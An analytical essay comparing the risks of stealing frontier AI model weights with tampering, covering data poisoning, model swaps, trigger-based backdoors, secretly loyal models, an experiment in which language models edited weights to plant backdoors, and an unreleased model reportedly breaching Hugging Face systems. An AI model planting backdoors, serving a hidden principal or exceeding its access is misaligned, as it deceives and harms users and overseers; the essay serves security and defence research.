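# Comparing the risks of tampering with frontier model weights and of stealing them

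## What it means to steal or to tamper with a model's weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. An intruder can copy these numbers or change them. Security work for developers of frontier models (models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) has mostly dealt with copying. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, covers only "theft, copying, or mimicry". Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that government and industry pay too little attention to improper changes to a model, and that developers have no comparable framework for guarding against them.

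The disagreement is narrower than it may sound. RAND's researchers called integrity important but left it out of their scope, and Banerjee and Aarne do not dispute the case for guarding against theft. They want more effort to prevent tampering. How much more depends first on what "theft" and "tampering" mean, and the terms are less settled than they look.

### From training data to the copies that serve users

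A neural network passes information through layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. Training sets the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the network makes mistakes and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of various connections to improve its performance, over billions or trillions of examples. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage.

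Tampering can be harder to detect in a model than in ordinary software, because no engineer writes the model's weights. In ordinary software, a developer writes explicit instructions, and a security tool can flag a line that someone has altered. A model's behaviour comes from patterns in its training data, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who slips bad examples into that data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

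Developers start by gathering and cleaning data, much of it from the public internet. Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, then runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". During this stage, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, and record how well each one predicts data held back from training. Post-training refines the base model on smaller, more carefully chosen material, using worked examples, rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification.

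The public uses models through larger systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Servers hold copies of the weights and run them whenever a user sends a request. Developers continue to fine-tune a model after its release, which changes its weights.

| Stage | What a thief could copy | What a tamperer could change |
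|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Nothing yet: no weights exist | Public text and code that the developer will gather, or the filters that clean it |
| Pre-training | Checkpoints, generally worth more as training goes on | The selected data, the training software, a saved checkpoint |
| Post-training | Nearly finished weights | Worked examples, human ratings, reward signals |
| After final testing | The finished weights | The approved file, before it reaches the servers |
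| Serving users | Any complete copy on a server | The running copy, by putting another in its place |
| Later updates | Each new version | New training data, including users' feedback |

A thief needs one good copy from anywhere in the lower rows of that table. The original stays in place, and the developer can go on serving it unchanged. A tamperer can start in more places, including some outside the company, but the change has to survive every later stage and reach the copy that people use.

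Mimicry, the last item in RAND's scope, is a borderline case. In distillation, for example, someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, without needing access to the teacher's weights. The student may imitate the teacher well, but its weights are different, so distillation is not theft in the strict sense of copying the weights themselves.

### Three security goals

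Security engineers sort such dangers by which of three goals they threaten: confidentiality, integrity and availability. NIST, the US standards agency, cites federal law's definition of integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* reproduces the companion definitions, in which confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, and availability means timely and reliable access.

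Stealing a model's weights breaches their confidentiality but not their integrity, while tampering breaches their integrity, sometimes without any loss of confidentiality. For example, a person can plant text on public websites in the hope that a developer will train on it, without ever seeing the weights. An attack that knocks a data centre offline breaches availability, which Banerjee and Aarne think market incentives already protect fairly well, since an outage immediately costs the company revenue.

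For AI, they define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They apply the term to the weights, the training data, and the infrastructure that trains and runs the model.

That wide definition covers two kinds of tampering that behave differently. Tampering in the narrow sense means changing or replacing existing weights. An attacker might set some of them to zero, add random noise to them, or carry out a model swap, which means replacing the approved weights with another version before or during deployment. Tampering in the broad sense also includes changes to data or systems that cause the developer's own training run to produce the wrong weights. The leading example is data poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters training data to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants.

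A developer can catch a swap by comparing the file on the server with a digital fingerprint of the file it approved. After successful poisoning, the two match because the developer approved the compromised file.

Participants in the debate use both senses of "tampering", often without saying when they switch. Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoning as the main route and rank direct edits to the weights lower, except for the model swap, which worries them. They exclude bugs that merely slow down a company's training infrastructure, though they consider such attacks plausible. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, focuses on the weights. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that the law's critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to weights, modification of them and exfiltration (copying them out), when certain harm results. The law therefore covers both theft and narrow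 tampering. It is less clear from the wording whether a poisoned training run counts as "modification" of the weights, because nobody altered a finished file.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne also divide tampering by its effect. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more costly to run, while model subversion makes it serve the attacker's purposes. For example, a sabotaged coding model writes worse code in general, but a subverted one may write excellent code except in the few places where the attacker wants a vulnerability.

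A model that fails can still be subverted, if it fails on the attacker's cue and to the attacker's benefit. One of their examples is an autonomous drone that functions normally until it detects a particular visual marker on the battlefield, and then malfunctions or fails to engage the target.

They sort subversion into three grades. The crudest is systematic bias, where the model leans the same way across many topics and contexts, as when poisoned data makes it favour the Chinese Communist Party. Such a model could do real damage if every government employee relied on it for policy research. But they rank this grade as the least worrying because anyone who asks the model enough political questions can detect the bias.

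A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. Banerjee, in the essay *Why Securing AI Model Weights Isn't Enough* (2026), imagines a model that writes insecure code whenever its input contains the text "var_47". Ordinary testing would probably miss this backdoor, but it would affect only codebases that contain that text. A backdoor triggered by any American codebase would affect far more victims, but testers would also be far more likely to trigger it. Banerjee doubts that such a "trigger-happy" backdoor would get through testing before release.

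Backdoors can also arise without an attacker. The security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publishes prompts that bypass models' safeguards, and many of them circulated on the social network X. The company xAI trained its model Grok 4 on data from X. According to Banerjee, a prompt consisting of an exclamation mark followed by Pliny's name was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee treats the episode as an accident. Evidence of a backdoor is therefore not automatically evidence of tampering, because "backdoor" describes how a model behaves and not how it came to behave that way.

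The third and most serious grade is the secret loyalty.

### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without anyone disclosing this loyalty to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, might be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful party. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work by the research organisation Forethought, also requires that someone caused the loyalty intentionally.

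The intention condition affects how to classify a case that Kwon and colleagues cite. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 consulted the stated views of Elon Musk, xAI's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described the behaviour as unintended. Grok 4 might qualify as secretly loyal under the shorter definition, but the stricter one also requires that somebody intended the behaviour. This makes the stricter definition more useful for determining whether an attack took place.

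Kwon's earlier post, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), distinguishes secret loyalties from standard backdoors by what the attacker specifies. The attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour of a standard backdoor at training time, but gives a secretly loyal model a goal, such as advancing a certain person's interests, and leaves it to work out which actions would serve that goal in each situation. This demands more of the model, which has to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, and weigh the risk of detection. Banerjee and Aarne attribute the difference mainly to the model's capability and observe that the method of attack could be identical. The two accounts are compatible, because a vague instruction is only useful if the model is capable of acting on it.

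Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales. Activation breadth measures how widely the loyalty activates, from a single attacker-defined trigger to continuous assessment of every situation. Action-space breadth measures how freely the model chooses its actions, from one predetermined action to whatever it judges best.

A model at the narrow end of both scales might, on reading a password, insert one particular vulnerability into a program for the benefit of a foreign intelligence service. Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (Forethought, 2026) describes a model at the broad end, which uses its full strategic awareness to pursue a hidden goal all the time, with no password. The example goal is to "advance person X's interests and propagate this secret loyalty to other powerful AIs". A model can also be narrow on one scale and broad on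 the other. For example, it might lie dormant until it receives a password and then use its own judgement freely.

The narrow example is both a backdoor and a secret loyalty, and this overlap causes some confusion about how advanced the threat is. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and that these loyalties evade black-box audits, which test a model only through its outputs. Banerjee and Aarne, writing in the same year, judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, and expected that to change in the near future. These claims are compatible because the working demonstrations are narrow, while Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for the broad end.

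### When the chief executive orders the change

Many definitions of integrity depend on authorisation. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, from Schneier on Security, defines integrity as the guarantee that nobody will modify data without authorisation and that every transformation remains verifiable. The first condition works well for identifying tampering by a hacker, but poorly when the tampering is done by the person who grants authorisation.

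Suppose a chief executive tells a few engineers to train the company's next model to favour the executive's own interests, and tells neither the board nor the auditors nor the customers. Everyone involved has valid credentials. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. The law is also unsettled, as they know of no court that has tested the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, against authorised employees who subvert a model through legitimate access. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes a clause of that law concerning "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The clause plainly covers a rogue engineer, but whether it covers the executive depends on whether a change the executive ordered counts as "unauthorized".

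The executive may not need the engineers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a company whose leader has replaced staff with obedient AI systems, and could direct them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the leader without any other human knowing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who wrote the paper, consider leaders within AI projects the greatest source of this risk, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries.

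Banerjee and Aarne's definition still covers the executive's change, because it includes modifications that are "secret or unauthorized", and the change is secret even if it is authorised on paper.

The word "secret" also needs limits. AI companies keep much of their training process private, partly to protect legitimate trade secrets, so an unpublished training recipe cannot count as tampering just because outsiders have not seen it. Banerjee's later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), offers a tighter test, under which the model must advance its principal's interests in a way concealed from other legitimate actors, including the developer. If the principal runs the developer, "the developer" presumably has to mean the rest of the organisation, such as the board and the security staff. Kwon and colleagues list operators, auditors and users instead. The executive's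 order counts as secret under either list.

A loyalty that a company declares falls outside both tests. For example, the company might state in its model spec, the document that sets out how a model should behave, that the model favours the company's own products. Customers could then object or leave, and regulators could respond. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle declared loyalties, and they argue for technical defences only against undeclared ones.

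## Why security work for AI developers began with theft

Much of the vocabulary AI developers now use for model security comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and described five levels of protection for a model's weights, all against theft. When they describe the report's scope, they mention integrity once, in a list of other matters that "play important roles", along with availability, the misuse of legitimate access and planning for the aftermath of a theft.

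Each level corresponds to a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who attack opportunistically |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders: roughly 10 experienced people with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many foreign intelligence agencies: about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million |
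| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion |

The emphasis on theft had not yet produced strong protection against it when Thiergart (2025) wrote *Security*. Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works on how AI developers could reach SL5, the highest level.

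RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a rival who steals them could save years of work. The report identified 44 ways to steal or leak an insight and defined five new security levels that parallel the original ones. A developer that wants to protect its insights must also protect the weights of models that use them, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to build a model.

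### The wording of company policies and laws

Company safety policies also emphasize theft, though tampering has begun to appear in them. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic defined its security standards as protection against "unauthorized access, theft, or compromise" and said that they should maintain the integrity of models throughout their lifecycle.

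Anthropic set itself a narrower test. The company requires a stricter set of safeguards, called *ASL-3*, for more dangerous models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the ASL-3 security test, which was whether the company was highly protected against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The review grades this part of the policy under "containment", a term that fits preventing theft better than preventing tampering.

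When Anthropic described its planned ASL-3 controls in October 2024, it presented tight limits on access to the weights as a way to "reduce risk of weights exfiltration". It also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. Some other controls protected integrity, but mainly that of the surrounding software. Packages had to carry records of their origin, and staff computers could run only approved programs. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. These insiders could steal weights, but they are also well placed to alter private training data.

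Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) deals with tampering more directly. It recommends that developers of models capable of helping with novel chemical or biological weapons guard against harm from "stolen or modified model weights". For models that could automate AI research, it recommends controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from modifying a model without authorisation. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody has trained such models to have dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These recommendations would cover an executive who secretly has a model trained for personal loyalty.

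But they are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors do not. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists the commitments that hold regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic will maintain at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, and will pursue the goals in a published roadmap once its models can automate research.

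One of those goals is effectively a defence against tampering, though Anthropic doesn't call it that. The company wants an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by insiders. The AI would also look for training processes or data that conflict with the constitution, the public document that defines how Anthropic's models should behave.

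Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0, most recently in July 2026. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, claims that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". The inclusion of this claim suggests that Anthropic now regards deliberate subversion as a risk it has to assess.

OpenAI started similarly, promising in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, to match its security to a model's risk level "to prevent model exfiltration". Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a separate section on security. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging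 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had determined that another might have reached a critical level of cyber capability.

California's SB 53 treats tampering and theft more evenly, since it covers both modifying the weights and moving them. The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes that companies tell the government how they protect both "the integrity of the training process" and the weights from theft. That wording clearly covers the poisoning of a training run, which SB 53's wording may not.

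### Why theft was the easier place to start

RAND's researchers explained their scope by citing the value of the weights to an attacker and the feasibility of protecting them. These reasons mainly explain why they chose weights over other parts of an AI system, such as its training data or its architecture (the structure of the network before training). They gave no separate reason for studying theft of the weights but not tampering with them.

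In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024) as *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the report's first author, described integrity as "a whole additional world" and said that the team had decided to "at least start" with confidentiality. That is a reason to work on confidentiality first, but it does not imply that tampering is less dangerous.

There are strong practical reasons to start with weights. The file is so large that unauthorised copying is easier to notice or prevent. Few people need to read the whole file, since most staff can use the weights through interfaces without copying them. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer does not have exclusive control over it.

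The SL5 Task Force has since proposed a defence that relies on the large size of the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the isolated area where the weights are kept. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than five years to copy them over the network, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

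This limit does not protect against data poisoning, because poisoned data travels inwards. The attacker may also need very little of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and put the total at about 287,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly a megabyte of text. A developer cannot block all incoming data either, because the model needs data to train on.

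The size of the weights therefore helps explain why researchers worked on theft before poisoning. It explains less well why they left out model swaps, since checking a file's fingerprint is arguably simpler than preventing every copy from leaking. If researchers had chosen problems only by how tractable they were, model swaps would have been a natural early choice.

RAND's choice of algorithmic insights as its second subject is also hard to explain by convenience. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider insights harder to protect than weights, because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A researcher can give one away in a casual conversation. RAND still extended its levels to insights before integrity, perhaps because a framework for protecting one secret adapts readily to another. The researchers could keep the same classes of attacker and ask how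 each might get the information. For integrity, they would have had to ask what an attacker could change and whether anyone would notice.

Past leaks probably contributed too. RAND's introduction mentions at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone leaked one of the most capable models of its time. But Nevo did not consider the best-known leak, that of Meta's Llama model in 2023, a major security event, because Meta was giving the model to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it openly.

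Security specialists also had precedents for tampering. Nevo's main example of a sophisticated breach was the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders altered the software of a company that supplies network-management tools. Its updates then carried a backdoor to 18,000 organisations, and the intruders used it to take documents from some of them, so a breach of integrity led to breaches of confidentiality. In 2024, the field had no well-known equivalent for a frontier AI model. Banerjee and Aarne now offer one from 2025, when Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, giving users a way around its safeguards.

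Commercial interest may also explain the early focus on theft, though this is an inference, and neither RAND nor Nevo gave it as a reason for leaving integrity aside. RAND's researchers observe that companies have always had a commercial motive to secure their models. A competitor with stolen weights gets for almost nothing what the developer paid a great deal to make. Companies also have reason to fear tampering, because an integrity failure would damage their reputation, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. But a hidden backdoor does not harm a developer's reputation until somebody finds it, which probably weakens the incentive to look for one.

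Export controls may have encouraged the same habit of thought, though this too is an inference. They exist to keep valuable goods and technology from reaching the wrong country, and it is easy to treat a file of weights as one of those goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* shows how checks for tampering can become a means of controlling possession. It suggests that auditors check AI chips for tampering, and lists proof that nobody has diverted or smuggled the chips among the benefits. A government that thinks about weights this way will ask where they are before it asks whether anyone has altered them.

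### Whether theft was also the greater danger

RAND's remaining reason is that the weights are valuable to an attacker. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Once somebody has the weights, running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Nevo pointed out that a thief avoids the cost of training and escapes the developer's safeguards. The developer cannot monitor a copy on someone else's computers, and the thief can remove the model's trained refusals by training it further.

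This is a good reason to protect weights, but it does not show that theft is worse than tampering. Having so much value in one file also helps a tamperer, because everyone who uses the model depends on copies of that file, and a single successful change could reach all of them.

Nevo's priorities are a better reason to put theft first. "I'm most concerned about just the abuse of these models", Nevo said, naming biological weapons as a particular worry. If misuse is the main danger, a stolen model is worse than most tampered ones. A terrorist group with its own copy can ask for help with a weapon, and nobody will refuse or report the request. The developer can still monitor a tampered model on its own servers, and the tampering may have nothing to do with weapons.

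The structure of company policies suggests that others shared this priority. Developers impose stricter safeguards when a model passes a threshold for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model with "High" capability. Such rules make theft an obvious concern, since a thief can obtain the dangerous capability without the safeguards. They draw less attention to tampering, which can do harm through a model below every threshold.

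The harm from a stolen model depends mostly on what the model can do, while the harm from a tampered model also depends on how much people rely on it. Few attackers would bother to tamper with a model that nobody trusted with important work. Tampering was therefore a less pressing concern in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks, than it is now. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and they expect attackers' incentives to grow as governments use AI for more tasks.

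Anthropic's 2026 policy reflects the change. Alongside its thresholds for weapons, it has one for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, because such a system could carry out sabotage, whether or not anyone directed it to. This threshold depends partly on the system's position in an organisation, which also gives attackers a reason to subvert the system.

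The case for putting theft first also depends on the thief being behind in AI. In the May 2025 talk, Thiergart described sabotaging models and their training data as a threat that had "recently entered the conversation". Thiergart argued that if China caught up with the United States, each side would have a much stronger incentive to sabotage the other's models, especially once AI could do much of the research needed to build its successors. A state that already has a comparable model gains less by stealing one. Terrorists and weaker states would still have much to gain from theft, so this objection weakens the argument from national competition more than it weakens Nevo's worry about misuse.

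### Whether integrity now has its own framework

Banerjee and Aarne say that integrity lacks a framework equivalent to RAND's that maps the threats, defines security levels and gives concrete guidance on defence. They describe even confidentiality as only partially addressed. They propose that NIST develop voluntary standards that cover theft and also add integrity protections at SL3, SL4 and SL5.

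The closest thing to an answer so far is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force released in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues list confidentiality, integrity and availability as its objectives, and the assets to protect include any inputs that an attacker could use to poison or backdoor a model. They treat poisoned training data as a form of malicious code. Under the draft, a developer would hold all outside data in an isolated staging area until it had passed automated screening and human review, and the specialised chips that handle the weights would run only code with a valid cryptographic signature.

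The draft is a substantial step towards what Banerjee and Aarne want, but it covers only the highest level and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. In places, it also still treats theft as the default threat. For example, its rules for constructing secure buildings depend on whether a developer is mainly worried about theft of weights and cryptographic keys or also about sabotage.

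The draft's guidance is also weaker on poisoning than on theft. It sets out a physical limit against theft over the network that should work even when other defences fail, provided that the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs to send. It requires screening against poisoning, but its authors concede that the best available measures are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so a developer could follow every instruction and still train on poisoned data. The draft lists whether reliable detection is feasible as an open question.

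Standards for signing models are more developed but cover less. OpenSSF (2025) published a common format that lets a recipient verify where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it since. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) addresses records of a model's origin and development. Signatures are a practical defence against someone swapping the model but, like fingerprints, they cannot reveal whether its training was poisoned.

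Some existing protection against theft also helps prevent tampering, because an intruder who cannot reach the weights can neither copy nor replace them. A RAND tool that matches security controls to types of attack lists storing weights on secure servers, away from local devices, as a way to reduce "the risk of theft and tampering".

This overlap may explain why people have begun to use RAND's levels for more than RAND designed them to cover. Anthropic's version 3.0 recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" against both stolen and modified weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also cites RAND's levels as an example of how governments might codify protections for training integrity and weights. But RAND's researchers set each level's requirements by considering how to stop a thief. A developer could meet SL4 as RAND defines it without considering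 whether an equally strong attacker could poison its training data.

Banerjee and Aarne's specific criticism still holds, because none of these efforts provides graded levels of protection for integrity. Their broader complaint, that government and industry pay too little attention to integrity, has become harder to judge now that signing formats, a draft standard and at least one major company's policy have begun to address integrity. Part of the remaining gap is technical, since nobody can yet specify a reliable way to find well-hidden poisoned data in trillions of tokens of training data. Banerjee and Aarne would therefore write the SL3 protections first and leave the higher levels until research has produced defences that work.

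## What each attack requires

To steal a frontier model, an attacker has to complete several steps in order, and failing at any of them usually ends the attempt. Tampering can be much simpler, because anyone who can publish a web page can try to poison a model without breaking into anything. But this gives an outsider little control over what the model learns. Precise control usually requires access inside the company, as theft does.

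### The steps of a theft

A thief first has to gain access to the weights. RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to a model's weights, in nine categories. They included a vector if they found evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for attacks that had never become public.

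| Category | Vectors | Example | Would it also help a tamperer? (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor does not know about | Yes |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Yes, if that employee can change files |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the cryptography that checks who is logging in | Yes |
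| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | Partly: altering a spare copy helps only if the developer goes on to use it |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Reconstructing a model from its answers | Partly: extraction and distillation only make copies |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Inferring secrets from a machine's power use | Partly: eavesdropping only reveals information |
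| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in | Yes |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier's software | Yes |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or extorting staff | Yes |

Most of these methods only get an attacker into a system, where the attacker can then choose to steal the weights or tamper with them. RAND's researchers left out poisoning training data because it is unlikely to be part of a theft. A tamperer can therefore use most of a thief's methods and some others.

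RAND sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), which match the five security levels. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that OC1 is often one person with several days and up to $1,000, and that OC2 is a more skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000. Experts scored how likely a single operation from each class would be to succeed at each attack against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. Eight of the 38 attacks looked infeasible for anyone below OC4, the class that covers the routine work of leading intelligence agencies. That leaves up to 30 for criminals, insiders and hobbyists, and some of these are cheap. For $180, anyone can buy a USB cable that looks ordinary but gives an attacker remote control of any computer it is plugged into.

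The scores for the strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5, deserve less confidence. Experts disagreed about them much more than about the weaker classes, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

An intruder on the company's network still needs a readable copy of the weights. Developers can encrypt the weights in storage, but most systems have to decrypt them to run the model, and a thief who already controls the server can wait until then. An insider may already have access. In 2024 Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously, and that many of them needed it for their work. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer could not secure its weights without cutting that number drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought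 such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

In principle, a thief could work out the weights from the model's answers without breaking in, which is known as model extraction. Researchers have recovered one layer of OpenAI's production models this way, using only the public interface. Nevo knew of nobody who had extracted a whole frontier model. The best argument that nobody can is that a billion bits of answers cannot determine ten trillion bits of weights.

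Nevo thought this argument was weaker than it looks. A copy that keeps only four of every 16 bits still works reasonably well, and many frontier models consist of several "experts", of which a thief might need only one in eight. Together, these reduce ten trillion bits to about 310 billion. By Nevo's estimate, ChatGPT was producing at least 100 billion bits a day in 2024, so someone who received a tenth of its answers would collect that much in about a month. But this shows only that enough information leaves the company. The thief would also need a method for turning the answers back into weights, and would have to pose as millions of users to avoid notice.

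A thief who has read the weights directly then has to move them. If they fill two terabytes, as in the SL5 Task Force's example, copying them at one megabyte a second takes about 23 days. A connection of 100 megabytes a second cuts this to under six hours but makes the traffic easier to notice. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time at the slower speed to about six days.

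An output limit like the one in the draft SL5 standard would make copying the weights far slower. Nevo suggested letting staff run any code they like on the weights, as long as no more than 100 bits a second comes out, because people cannot take in information faster than that. At that rate, copying two terabytes would take about 5,000 years. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to such work. A network limit does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so RAND's SL5 adds strict rules on taking data out of the room.

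The remaining steps are easier. Two terabytes is too much for one AI chip, so the thief needs a group of linked servers. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights may only partly reveal. Nevo called such requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. They are harder for an individual to meet than for a state or a company, but an individual can publish the weights and let others find the servers. The last step is to remove the model's safeguards. Nevo said one lesson of the leak of Meta's Llama model was that this is easy.

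### What has leaked so far

Neither of the two best-known leaks of capable models required a break-in. Meta was already giving out Llama freely, and as far as Nevo knew, one person who had the weights posted them. In 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French company, anonymously uploaded Miqu, a model similar to Mistral Medium, to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said the company had been distributing the model quite openly to customers. Because the owners had already given the weights to outsiders, both leaks are poor guides to how hard it would be to steal weights that a company is trying to keep to itself.

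The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) recorded no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case seems to have come to light since. Competitors have instead obtained similar capabilities through distillation, which avoids the harder steps of stealing weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

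The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that theft is hard. Attackers may have preferred distillation or stolen weights without anyone noticing. RAND's researchers point out that most skilled, persistent intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

### Changing the finished weights

Tampering with a model's finished weights starts with the same break-in as stealing them, but the attacker needs permission to write to the file. This is separate from permission to read it, and a company may give the two to different people. The tamperer does not have to transfer the large file out, find servers to run it on or remove safeguards, because the developer will run the altered model on its own machines.

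Controlling the result used to be the harder part. Banerjee and Aarne discuss two kinds of direct edit, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, but these only damage the model. To plant a particular behaviour, the attacker has to know which weights to change and by how much. Specialists have developed algorithms for this. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether an attacker could use a general-purpose language model instead.

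Researchers gave five language models the weights of three small neural networks and a plain-English description of the backdoor they wanted in each. One network recognised handwritten digits, another classified photographs, and the third, a small language model called Qwen2.5-0.5B, sorted news articles into categories. For example, the backdoor in the news model was to label any article ending with the word "flag" as sport. The five models could inspect and change the weights, but could not run the target network, see examples of its task or use the usual mathematics of training. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three networks.

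| Target | Weights that GPT-6 Astra changed | Accuracy on ordinary inputs, before and after | Editing models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recogniser | 6 | 94.99%, 94.99% | 5 of 5 |
| Photograph classifier | 83,407 (0.75%) | 91.96%, 90.53% | 4 of 5 |
| News classifier | 119,300 (0.02%) | 94.79%, 94.50% | 1 of 5 |

The trigger worked on every test input in each of Astra's edited networks. In the news classifier, the other four editing models' triggers worked at most 3.45% of the time, and two of those models badly damaged the classifier's ordinary performance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash planted its backdoor in the photograph classifier, but reduced the network's accuracy to 69%, which a developer would probably notice.

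These targets are tiny compared with frontier models. The news classifier has about 494 million weights, while a two-terabyte model with two bytes per weight has a trillion, roughly 2,000 times as many. Making a classifier choose the wrong label is also much simpler than making a coding model write subtly insecure programs. Wang and colleagues had records only of the edited networks, so they could not say how often a new request would succeed. They mention a Microsoft project called Lazarus that comes closer to a practical attack. It reprograms a few dormant neurons so that AI agents take malicious actions when they encounter a trigger, though it relies on a specialised procedure.

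Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could already write to the weights, so their experiment suggests that tampering may soon require less skill, but not less access. It also weakens Banerjee and Aarne's case for ranking direct edits as a low priority. They argue that zeroed weights and random noise are easy to spot, but an edit that changes one weight in 5,000 and barely affects accuracy would be harder to spot.

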